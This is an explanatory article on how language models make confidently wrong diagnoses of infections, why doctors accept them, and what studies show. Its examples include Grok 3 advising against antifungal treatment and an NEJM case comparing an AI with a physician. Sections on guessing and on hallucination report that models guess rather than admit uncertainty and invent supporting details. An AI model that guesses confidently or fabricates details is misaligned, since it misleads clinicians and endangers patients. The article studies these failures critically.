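# Confidently wrong AI diagnoses of infectious disease: how they happen, why doctors accept them, and whether a second check helps

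## How infections are diagnosed, and what it means for a model to be confident

Bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites cause infectious diseases, and doctors routinely have to work out which one is making a patient ill. Infections account for roughly 10% of outpatient visits in the United States, as Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues note in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026), but more than 80% of the country's counties have no infectious disease physician. A doctor with no specialist to consult can now ask a language model such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in written language. These answers tend to read well whether or not they are right. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence or without any sign of doubt. It can lead to a patient with a serious infection getting the wrong drug,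 or no drug, when treatment is needed within hours.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

The doctor first asks about the patient's symptoms, earlier illnesses and medication, then examines the patient and draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. Test results move some diseases up the list and remove others. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe diagnosis as a cycle in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015). The doctor gathers information, interprets it, settles on a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if that diagnosis isn't yet good enough to act on. Before a risky test or treatment, the doctor checks whether the leading diagnosis accounts for all the signs. That check may be the last chance to notice a disease missing from the list, such as the fungal pneumonia after influenza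 that two language models left out.

Behind the list are probabilities, though doctors seldom write them down. Pretest probability is how likely a disease is before the test result comes in. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating it, and the rule is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Then:

post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

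The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity/(1 − specificity), where sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

A hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, for a positive result. A positive result would raise the probability of infection to about 27% for a patient who started at 2%, and to about 89% for one who started at 30%. Clinicians sometimes overlook this difference. The National Academies cite studies in which they mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for real infection. The starting probability also matters when the result is negative, since a patient who started at 80%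 would still have about a 30% chance of infection.

Symptoms have likelihood ratios too, but older textbooks rarely give them. *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio* criticizes these textbooks, for example, for listing frequent and painful urination as signs of a urinary tract infection without indicating how strongly either symptom suggests one.

### Why infections are difficult

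The pretest probability of an infection depends heavily on where the patient has been. Knowing the country may not be enough. *Fever in the Returning Traveler* gives the example of Suriname, where most cities are practically free of malaria but remote border areas still carry a risk. The dates of travel also matter because *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite, typically takes more than seven days to cause illness. A single night in a malarial region is therefore an implausible explanation for a fever the next day. Contact with river or flood water raises suspicion of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. A language model can take these places, dates and exposures into account only if someone enters them.

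Where a patient lives also changes the odds. *Recommendations for Updating Fever and Inflammation of Unknown Origin* advises doctors to consider local prevalence and travel when they investigate an unexplained fever, but adds that no study has measured how well a travel history predicts what follows. Doctors estimate pretest probability from the symptoms, the mechanism of the disease and the local epidemiology, but *Clinical Prediction of Coronavirus Disease-2019* points out that clinical information is scarce early in a pandemic.

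A model's answers may also reflect what is typical in a different region from the patient's. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four models 207 short practice questions for the Chinese specialist examination. Tuberculosis questions accounted for 64% to 67% of the errors made by ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 44% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Wu and colleagues suspect that training on mostly Western text is part of the reason. However, the counts are small (DeepSeek-R1 made only 16 errors), and tuberculosis also accounted for half the errors made by Chinese doctors who took the same test.

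Finding a microbe in a patient doesn't prove that it is causing disease, because people can carry microbes without being ill from them, which is called colonization. Many people, particularly older people and those with catheters, have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms, and they usually don't need antibiotics. Gorenshtein and colleagues therefore want a doctor to confirm symptoms before anyone acts on a model's report of a catheter infection. Where malaria parasites are common, people can also carry them without being ill, so a blood test may correctly detect the parasite in a feverish patient even though something else is causing the fever. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* therefore treats whether a patient has the parasite and whether it is causing the fever as separate questions.

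Tests can also be done too early to detect an infection. An HIV antibody test may stay negative for weeks after infection because the body has not yet made enough antibody to detect. The sensitivity to use in Bayes' rule is the test's sensitivity at the point in the illness when the patient was tested, which can be far below the published figure.

Doctors often can't wait for better information, so they start treatment on a best guess and use the patient's response as further evidence. Final results on which antibiotics will work can take up to 72 hours, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026). The same review describes a randomized trial of software (not a language model) that predicted resistance a day sooner than usual in patients infected with *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.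 In the group with the software, 11.5% of patients died within 14 days, compared with 15.1% in the comparison group.

A missed infection can therefore be fatal, and a contagious patient who isn't isolated can infect others. Treating everyone just in case would also do harm, because needless antimicrobials (drugs that kill or inhibit microbes) have side effects and help resistant strains spread. Researchers linked antimicrobial resistance to an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019.

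### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts human writing well, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Many recent models write out long reasoning before the answer, and some search the web. This often helps, but the model still writes the answer one token at a time.

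Nothing in this procedure makes a fluent sentence a true one. Such models learn to predict plausible language, not what happens to patients, as *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the distinction. Gorenshtein and colleagues recount an early example. Asked for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain that mostly affects people with HIV, GPT-3.5 recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks. It reads like sound advice. A randomized trial had shown that starting so early increases deaths. Old knowledge produces the same effect: a model can apply outdated guidance "with perfect fluency", in the words of *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*

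Training can make matters worse by rewarding guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who optimize for such tests end up with models that guess. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would beat "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

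On the short questions in the Chinese examination, the four models in the study by Wu and colleagues scored between 87% and 92%, and the doctors scored 88%. On 43 complex cases with penalty-based scoring, the doctors scored 76.5% and the models scored between 54.5% and 66.5%. This is consistent with the argument about guessing but doesn't establish it, because the cases were also harder and the gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10).

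### Stated confidence, tone and calibration

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or as a number, such as "very likely" or 90%. An assured tone is a style of writing that may make no claim about certainty, but readers still respond to it. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

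Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write the condition as

P(answer correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single answer can't show this, because calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy across many answers.

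A model's confidence helps a doctor decide which answers to distrust only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail this test. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the doctor find the one answer in five that is wrong.

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model replies by generating more text. The confidence it states can differ from the probabilities it computed for the candidate answers, so Tahermazandarani and colleagues set out to collect both in their test with missing clinical information. According to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the internal probabilities of larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a doctor reading the reply on a screen doesn't see them.

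Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty, which is how probability is spread over all the possible answers. If a differential diagnosis puts malaria at 50% and typhoid at 45%, the doctor needs to test for both. If the other 50% is scattered over a dozen diseases, the doctor probably needs to ask the patient more questions. A doctor who sees only "50% malaria" can't tell which situation applies. Generalists would most want a second opinion on rare conditions, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models produce more false statements about these conditions, for which training text is sparse.

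### Automation bias

Confident errors do harm when people act on them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, where crews relied on automated cues and stopped looking for other evidence. They later found it in hospitals. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

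The clearest measurement comes from radiology. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to infections or to chatbots, partly because a mammogram rating is a category, while a language model supplies a paragraph of reasons. Fluent reasons could plausibly make the bias stronger, but *Augmentation or erosion?* cites no study that tested this directly.

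### Which models, and how much evidence

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most published studies tested models from 2024 and 2025. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two trials concern automation bias among doctors in Lahore. *Trust or Verify?* used ChatGPT-4o, and the protocol for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists ChatGPT-5.1.

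The choice of model matters a good deal. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes, which are written summaries of patients. Their combined scores for clinical reasoning ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis*. All of the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the alternatives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

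Scores like these go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (February 2026) cites an Oxford study of health advice that tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and notes that OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Findings about doctors last longer. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were responding to a simulated product, so no new model can make that result obsolete. Better models change how often doctors see wrong advice, and may also change how hard they look for it, since a tool that errs once in a hundred cases gives them little practice at catching errors.

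Many studies have examined generative AI in infectious disease, but few have assessed its safety or its use in actual care. Farquhar (2026) searched four databases and found 516 studies of language models and other generative AI in the field. Of these, 503 (97.5%) "did not assess hallucination or safety". Hallucination is the usual name for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Only ten studies reported use in actual care. None dealt with neglected tropical diseases, and most did not specify the version of the model, which makes it hard to tell how current their results are.

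The 97.5% figure needs some care. It leaves 13 studies that did look at safety, yet Gorenshtein and colleagues found safety problems documented in 28 of a much smaller set of 31 studies. The two reviews must have used different criteria. Gorenshtein and colleagues counted incomplete answers, the most common problem on their list, and excluded purely educational uses, which make up a sizeable part of Farquhar's collection. Farquhar also screened studies with automated rules, which agreed with a check sample 92.8% of the time. The safer reading is that few studies set out to measure harm, and that researchers who look for problems usually find some.

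Most of the 31 studies tested models under conditions closer to an exam than to clinical practice. Twenty-one used vignettes or invented cases, and ten used real clinical data. Most asked the model each question once, so they could not show whether its answer would change on a second try. One study that did follow real patients, 44 people with bloodstream infections, found that GPT-4's management plans were potentially harmful in 16% of cases. Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, found essentially no randomized trials of language models in infectious disease that measured deaths, antibiotic exposure or the time to the right treatment.

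## A fungal pneumonia after influenza that two models left out

Wu and colleagues tested their four models on ten real cases from a university hospital in Hangzhou, China, as well as on the examination questions. The patient in Case 1 had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, and had developed pneumonia after influenza. The patient got worse despite antiviral and antibacterial drugs, and patchy shadows appeared in several parts of the lungs. The reference diagnosis, which the researchers treated as correct, was invasive pulmonary aspergillosis. In this disease, *Aspergillus*, a mould whose spores people inhale all the time without harm, grows into the lung tissue.

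Severe influenza makes patients vulnerable to the mould. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that 10–20% of critically ill influenza patients develop the disease and that about half of those die. *Clinical and Microbiological Characteristics of Culture-Positive, Influenza-Associated Pulmonary Aspergillosis* describes 24 such patients among 215 people with severe influenza at a hospital in southern Taiwan. Twenty of the 24 developed it within a week of the influenza diagnosis. The same number had none of the immune problems that the standard research definition lists as risk factors, so a doctor who connects the mould only with leukaemia and transplants would not have suspected it in most of these patients.

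### What the models answered

The researchers asked each model for possible diagnoses, then tests, then treatment, following the order of a doctor's work. They used the public websites at default settings in October 2025 and took each model's first answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 left invasive aspergillosis out of their top three diagnoses.

A list of the three most likely diagnoses could omit the mould and still be accurate if bacterial pneumonia, worsening influenza and a flare-up of the COPD were each more likely. But doctors also use the list to decide what to test for, so a disease that kills half its victims should be on it even at a probability of 15%. Laboratories don't routinely search for *Aspergillus* in every pneumonia, so a doctor has to request the tests. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the test results regardless of what the models had listed. On a ward, a doctor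 who relied on either list might never have ordered the tests.

The next two results showed 500 units per millilitre of IgG antibody against *Aspergillus* in the patient's blood (the normal limit is 120) and 12 sequencing reads (fragments of DNA) matching *Aspergillus fumigatus* in fluid washed out of the lungs. Grok 3 replied that these findings "suggest possible colonization or chronic infection". It cited "negative GM and low sequence numbers" as reasons not to start an antifungal drug at once. GM is galactomannan, a sugar shed by the growing mould, which doctors test for in blood or lung fluid when they suspect the invasive disease. The reply allowed for treatment if the patient got worse or if a CT scan showed signs such as cavities.

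The patient had already got worse on two kinds of drug, so the exception Grok gave arguably applied. The reply doesn't fit the usual picture of a confident error well, because it is tentative about the diagnosis and firm only about treatment. Wu and colleagues don't say it invented a finding, and a doctor who checked each stated fact against the chart would probably have found nothing to correct.

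### Would a specialist have agreed?

The argument is partly reasonable, because IgG antibodies take time to build up and stay high in people who have lived with the mould for months. *Potential value of serum Aspergillus IgG antibody detection* found the antibody better at identifying chronic aspergillosis, a slow infection that often forms cavities, than the invasive kind. In *The diagnostic value of combined Aspergillus IgG antibody and galactomannan antigen detection*, 87 of 490 patients without *Aspergillus* disease also tested positive for the antibody. If a level four times the normal limit came only days after influenza, it could point to something that began before the influenza.

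The 12 reads are also hard to interpret, because laboratories have no agreed threshold. Mould DNA in a sample can come from contamination or from mould that is in the airways but has not invaded the lung. Denning, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic criteria for invasive pulmonary aspergillosis in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease patients*, accept sequencing as supporting evidence but warn that a positive result alone does not confirm invasive disease. Proof requires a tissue sample that shows the mould growing into the lung, and few patients with severe COPD are fit enough for a biopsy. Most diagnoses in practice are therefore "probable", and the findings of Wu and colleagues would support no more than that.

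Whether they support even that depends on which criteria are used. For influenza patients in intensive care, the usual definition is the one Verweij, Rijnders and colleagues proposed in *Review of influenza-associated pulmonary aspergillosis in ICU patients* (2020). It relies on galactomannan or a culture that grows the mould. An antibody and a dozen reads don't meet it, so Grok had a point by this definition. Experts wrote the definition because two earlier ones had worked poorly in influenza patients, according to *Diagnosis and management of invasive fungal diseases in non-neutropenic ICU patients*.

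Criteria written for COPD lead to the opposite answer. Under a 2007 set summarized by Denning and colleagues, the disease is probable when a patient with severe, steroid-treated COPD has lung lesions that don't respond to antibiotics, plus one positive laboratory test, which can be the IgG antibody test. Denning and colleagues replaced that set with a stricter one in July 2026. A patient admitted with a flare-up of COPD must now have at least two risk factors, such as recent steroid tablets, diabetes or heart failure. One positive test is enough if the CT scan shows a cavity or a "halo" around a lesion, but the patient needs two if the findings are less specific, such as patchy shadows. Antibody and sequencing tests both count, so Case 1 would qualify if the patient had the risk factors. The group estimates that a "probable" diagnosis has a more than 80% chance of being right.

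The newer criteria appeared nine months after Grok answered, so it could not have used them. But the 2007 set was available, as was the advice to suspect the mould when a severe influenza pneumonia fails to improve. Denning and colleagues also admit that their evidence is thin. They assume that tests perform roughly the same in people with COPD as in other patients. They concede that this may be wrong because so many people with COPD carry the mould harmlessly, a doubt that also appeared in Grok's answer.

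Doctors make the first mistake too. According to Denning and colleagues, hospital doctors usually attribute new shadows on a chest X-ray to bacteria, at least initially. A model trained on what doctors write may well have learned to do the same.

Specialists tend to disagree with Grok about treatment. In *IFUCISTRATEGY*, a survey of 63 intensive care specialists in Spain, 68% reported that they start an antifungal without waiting for laboratory results when an at-risk patient deteriorates on admission to intensive care and nothing else explains it. Nearly all (95%) reported sampling lung fluid and using its galactomannan result to guide treatment. These answers are compatible, since doctors can start the drug and then use the test result to decide whether to continue it. Denning and colleagues propose much the same approach for COPD, and insist that doctors stop the drug if the tests don't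 support the suspected diagnosis.

### What a negative test leaves behind

Grok gave weight to the negative galactomannan, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight that result deserves. If the pretest probability is 15%, the middle of the range for critically ill influenza patients, the pretest odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity.

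*Higher risk for influenza‐associated pulmonary aspergillosis (IAPA) in asthmatic patients* supplies test values from the right kind of patient. It followed 158 critically ill people with influenza in Switzerland, of whom 17 (10.8%) had aspergillosis. The blood test for galactomannan was positive in 57% of those with the disease who had the test and in 3% of those without it. That makes the sensitivity 57% and the specificity 97%:

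likelihood ratio = 0.43/0.97 = 0.443

post-test odds = 0.176 × 0.443 = 0.078, a probability of about 7%

So the negative test halves the probability, and one such patient in fourteen would still have the infection. Other studies give different values, and the probability depends a good deal on which fluid the laboratory tested. Grok's reply leaves out that detail.

| Galactomannan test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after a negative result, starting from 15% |
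|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, Swiss influenza patients | 57% | 97% | 7% |
| Blood, COPD (2016 study cited by Denning and colleagues) | 11% | 96% | 14% |
| Blood, COPD (2021 study cited by Denning and colleagues) | 60% | 74% | 9% |
| Lung fluid, Swiss influenza patients | 42% | 100% | 9% |
| Lung fluid, COPD (2016 study) | 67% | 96% | 6% |
| Lung fluid, COPD (2021 study) | 79% | 81% | 4% |

In the 2016 study the blood test missed eight out of nine infections, so a negative result was almost no evidence against infection. Testing lung fluid usually detects more infections. The Swiss figures are an exception, but they come from only 14 infected patients who had a blood test and 12 who had a lung fluid test. All these sensitivities may also be too high, because researchers often use the galactomannan result itself to help decide who has the disease.

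For the antibody test, Denning and colleagues list several studies that used a cut-off of 120 units. One found a sensitivity of 59.6% and a specificity of 77%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.6. Another found 45.9% and 92.3%, for a ratio of 6.0. Combined with the Swiss blood result, these ratios raise the probability from 7% back up to between 17% and 32%. Across all the rows of the table, the range is 11% to 49%.

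These numbers are rough. They assume that the two tests err independently, and the second study's controls were healthy people and people with bacterial pneumonia, who are easier to distinguish from patients with invasive aspergillosis than people with a chronic infection or harmless mould would be. On the other hand, the patient's result of 500 units was far above the cut-off, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Immune markers for pulmonary aspergillosis in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* that levels above 150 have a specificity of at least 95%. The calculation leaves out the 12 reads because nobody has published a likelihood ratio for so few.

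The remaining probability of infection matters to the patient because it helps determine whether treatment is justified. Suppose, for illustration, that withholding an antifungal from an infected patient does ten times as much harm as giving one to an uninfected patient. Treatment is then worthwhile once the odds of infection exceed one to ten, or a probability of about 9%. The whole 11% to 49% range is above that threshold. Grok's advice against treatment could therefore be wrong even if it correctly rated invasive disease as the less likely explanation.

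All this depends on the 15% starting probability, which applies to critically ill patients. Among people in hospital with a flare-up of COPD, only 1% to 4% have invasive aspergillosis. Starting from 3%, the Swiss blood test and the same two antibody studies give a final probability of 3% to 8%, and waiting for more results would look reasonable. A patient who has just had influenza and is failing treatment must start higher than the average COPD admission, though nobody can say exactly how much higher. The same test results can therefore support either decision, depending on how sick the doctor judges the patient to be.

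### Ignored clues and misread ones

One case can't show how models usually go wrong. Two larger studies, neither of them on infections, sorted wrong diagnoses by cause. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, gave seven models 67 difficult cases with gut symptoms, four times each, and classified the 928 wrong answers. Five gastroenterologists who had worked on the same cases classified 224 errors of their own. The older models, such as GPT-3.5, often lacked the necessary knowledge, while the better ones almost never did.

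| Cause of the wrong diagnosis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Five gastroenterologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 0% | 4% | 64% |
| Ignored a key clue | 39% | 73% | 11% |
| Misread a key clue | 55% | 19% | 16% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the doctors judged themselves and may have found it easier to admit that they had never heard of a disease than that they had overlooked something on the page. But the gap is very wide, which suggests that doctors and models fail for different reasons. That difference is a large part of the case for letting them work together.

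Case 1 fits the pattern the table shows for models. Grok and DeepSeek could surely have described aspergillosis after influenza if asked, but at the first stage they didn't connect it with a patient who was getting worse on antibiotics. At the treatment stage, Grok attributed the antibody and the DNA to the wrong condition, if the reference diagnosis is right.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, used finer categories of error. They tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of COPD and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage. Each model named three possible diagnoses from the history, then was given the test results and chose one. The models made 12 mistakes in 112 final answers on COPD, ten of which involved missing a specific feature of the disease. They made 55 mistakes on the rare disease.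 The most common cause, at 34% of the errors counted, was failing to use a result that ruled something out. Missed features accounted for 23%. In another 15%, the model had identified signs of the rare disease but chose a more common one.

That last pattern could explain the missing diagnosis in Case 1, because influenza, bacteria and COPD itself cause far more pneumonia and breathlessness than *Aspergillus* does. Grok's reply gave the negative result more weight than a test of that sensitivity allows, so neglect of negative evidence doesn't describe it. A doctor who has learned to check whether a model accounted for the negative findings would have accepted this answer.

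The same experiment shows that a model can still reach the right diagnosis after leaving it off its first list. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier relative of the model in the Hangzhou study, included relapsing polychondritis in its first three guesses in 12 of 28 cases but named it as the final diagnosis in 20. In at least eight cases, the test results led it to a disease it had not listed. Grok had a similar opportunity with the antibody and the sequences. This also agrees with the test of 21 models at Mass General Brigham, in which the high scores for final diagnosis came when the models had all the relevant patient information.

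For infections, the closest evidence comes from *HIVMedQA (2025)*, a set of questions about HIV care developed with an infectious disease physician. Models did worse on understanding and reasoning than on recalling facts. They also tended to favour what is common (frequency bias) and leaving things as they are (status quo bias). Advice to hold off on a new drug while a patient deteriorates looks like status quo bias, though a single reply can't establish a bias.

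Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 answers, often details that the model had made up to support its diagnosis. Within each model, however, answers with invented details were hardly more likely to be wrong than answers without them. Doctors should still look for such details, but they shouldn't trust an answer much more because it has none.

### The examination and the other nine cases

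Wu and colleagues' examination results show a similar but slight split between having knowledge and applying it to cases. On 122 questions of knowledge and its direct application, the models scored 87% to 93% and the doctors 85%. On 85 questions about simple cases, the models scored 87% to 92% and the doctors 93%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The tuberculosis questions account for DeepSeek-R1's whole lead on these 207 short questions. It got 7 of them wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and ChatGPT-5 got 14, 16 and 17 wrong. On everything else the four models were about level, with 9, 7, 9 and 9 errors. This fits the suspicion about Western training text, but there are two other explanations. The researchers questioned DeepSeek in Chinese and the other three in English, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. The examination is also marked according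 to Chinese practice, so an answer that follows another country's guidelines can count as an error without being bad medicine, though it would still mislead a doctor in Hangzhou.

Regional training text can't explain Case 1, in which DeepSeek made the same omission as Grok.

Three senior doctors rated the answers to the ten cases from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The models did well on average, and none was significantly better than another, but averages hide the kind of error that matters most here. Grok's treatment plans had a mean safety score of 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.26. With ten cases and whole-number scores, that combination is possible only if at least one plan scored 2 or lower, most likely the plan for case 1. ChatGPT-5's plans averaged 4.80, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

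Three residents, who were preparing for the specialist examination, also worked through the cases with and without help from the models:

| Mean score (1 to 5) | Models alone | Residents alone | Residents with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). The gain in completeness is much less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0015 against the residents alone and 0.0010 against the models alone). Most of that gain came from the choice of tests and the treatment plan. The residents alone already scored 4.80 for completeness of diagnosis, and help from the models raised that by only 0.10.

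A more complete answer is not necessarily better, because models write long lists, and a resident who copies from them will leave out less but may include tests the patient doesn't need. The raters had instructions to ignore polish, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that fluent answers tend to get higher ratings even when the reasoning is no better. If the residents saw each case a second time when they got the model's help, the second look may also explain some of the improvement.

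The numbers are too small to support much more than that. With three residents, one unusually careful or careless person can shift every average. The ten cases range from brain to bloodstream infections, with only about one of each kind. Each case's scores for diagnosis, tests and treatment are not independent, because a doctor who misses the disease will probably also choose the wrong tests and drugs. The raters all came from one department of the hospital that supplied the cases, so they may have shared its habits, including its view of how readily to treat a suspected mould. Wu and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many cases they would need, and most scores were already 4 or 5, which left little room for help to raise them.

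The study is therefore good evidence that models available in late 2025 could make a serious mistake about an infection, but it provides only weak evidence of how often they do. It also can't show whether a resident who read Grok's reply to Case 1 would have left the patient untreated. Larger trials of doctors working with models are better suited to testing that.

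## A sepsis case in the New England Journal of Medicine, argued by an AI and by a doctor

In October 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its first diagnosis written by an AI system, Dr. CaBot from Harvard Medical School. The journal printed Dr. CaBot's discussion next to one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a physician known for solving difficult cases. Both discussed Case 28-2025, a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen.

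The case comes from the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series the journal has run since 1923. The patient's doctors present the history and test results, an expert, usually one not involved in the patient's care, reasons towards a diagnosis, and the doctors then reveal the answer. Dhaliwal and CaBot received the same case presentation and initial imaging, and neither saw the other's reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician, the journal's companion publication. The editors printed CaBot's discussion word for word. They warned in a note that nobody had checked it for correctness and that any factual errors had been left in, as Caruso reports in Harvard's article about the event, *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*.

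### From a fever to a toothpick

The Ars Technica article *Man gets drunk, wakes up with a medical mystery that nearly kills him* (Mole, 2025) describes the patient's illness. A dull pain began in his lower right abdomen and back about two weeks before he reached the hospital. Nine days later he developed a fever and body aches. An urgent care clinic gave him fluids and a painkiller and sent him home. By the time he went back, his eyes were turning yellow, his blood pressure was low and his oxygen saturation had fallen to 85%.

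Hospital tests found very few platelets (the cell fragments that help blood clot), signs of liver disease and haziness in the lungs. Scans also showed a clot in the right kidney's vein and an odd bridge of soft tissue between that kidney and the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. His blood cultures grew *Streptococcus anginosus*, a bacterium that usually lives harmlessly in the upper airways but can cause an infection when something injures the gut.

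No single disease convincingly explained all this, so Dhaliwal looked for a sequence of events that could. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, accounted for the blood and liver findings. The species of bacterium suggested a gut injury. The duodenum was thickened, the tissue bridge began there, and an infection in the bridge could have caused the clot, so something had probably pierced the duodenum.

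Dhaliwal next considered the haziness in the man's lungs. Soil microbes from the man's construction work, or a parasite from Central America, where he was born, could have caused it. But its distribution fitted aspiration pneumonia better. People get aspiration pneumonia when they inhale food or other material, and the man drank heavily, which dulls the cough and gag reflexes. Dhaliwal reasoned that someone who had inhaled food might also have swallowed something that wasn't food. Coins, batteries and small bones tend to show up on scans, but plant material is easy to miss. That suggested a wooden object that people put in their mouths at meals, and Dhaliwal named a toothpick as "the leading suspect".

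On the man's third day in hospital, doctors passed a camera into his duodenum and found a toothpick that had gone through its wall into the right kidney. They removed it and treated him with antibiotics, and he recovered fully. Mole writes as if Dhaliwal's advice led to the procedure. Discussants in this series normally review cases the hospital has already diagnosed, so the man's own doctors presumably decided to do it.

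Dhaliwal also had an advantage over a doctor on a ward, because the journal picks cases that make good puzzles. A discussant can therefore give an unusual explanation a higher pretest probability than it would have in an ordinary patient with sepsis.

### "Comparable" or "incorrect"

Harvard and UCSF disagree about how well CaBot did. Caruso writes that its makers, Arjun Manrai and Thomas Buckley, were encouraged that it had reached a "comparable final diagnosis" by a different route. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025), a newsletter on diagnosis, called the doctor correct and CaBot "incorrect". Neither institution was neutral, since Manrai's laboratory is at Harvard and Dhaliwal, the doctor, works at UCSF.

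Neither account states what CaBot diagnosed, or at which step its reasoning departed from Dhaliwal's. CaBot's answer is in the journal article, which requires a subscription. Still, Dhaliwal's argument shows how both verdicts could be defensible, because a discussion could follow the same chain and stop before the end:

| Diagnosis | Findings it explains | What a doctor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis from *S. anginosus* | Blood and liver results | Give antibiotics and look for the source |
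| Infection spreading from a hole in the duodenum | The tissue bridge and the clot as well | Also find out what made the hole |
| A toothpick through the duodenum | The hole as well | Also remove the toothpick |

A reader could call the second answer comparable if the discussion only had to identify the infection, but would mark it wrong if the discussion also had to find the cause. The table is an illustration, and CaBot may have said something else.

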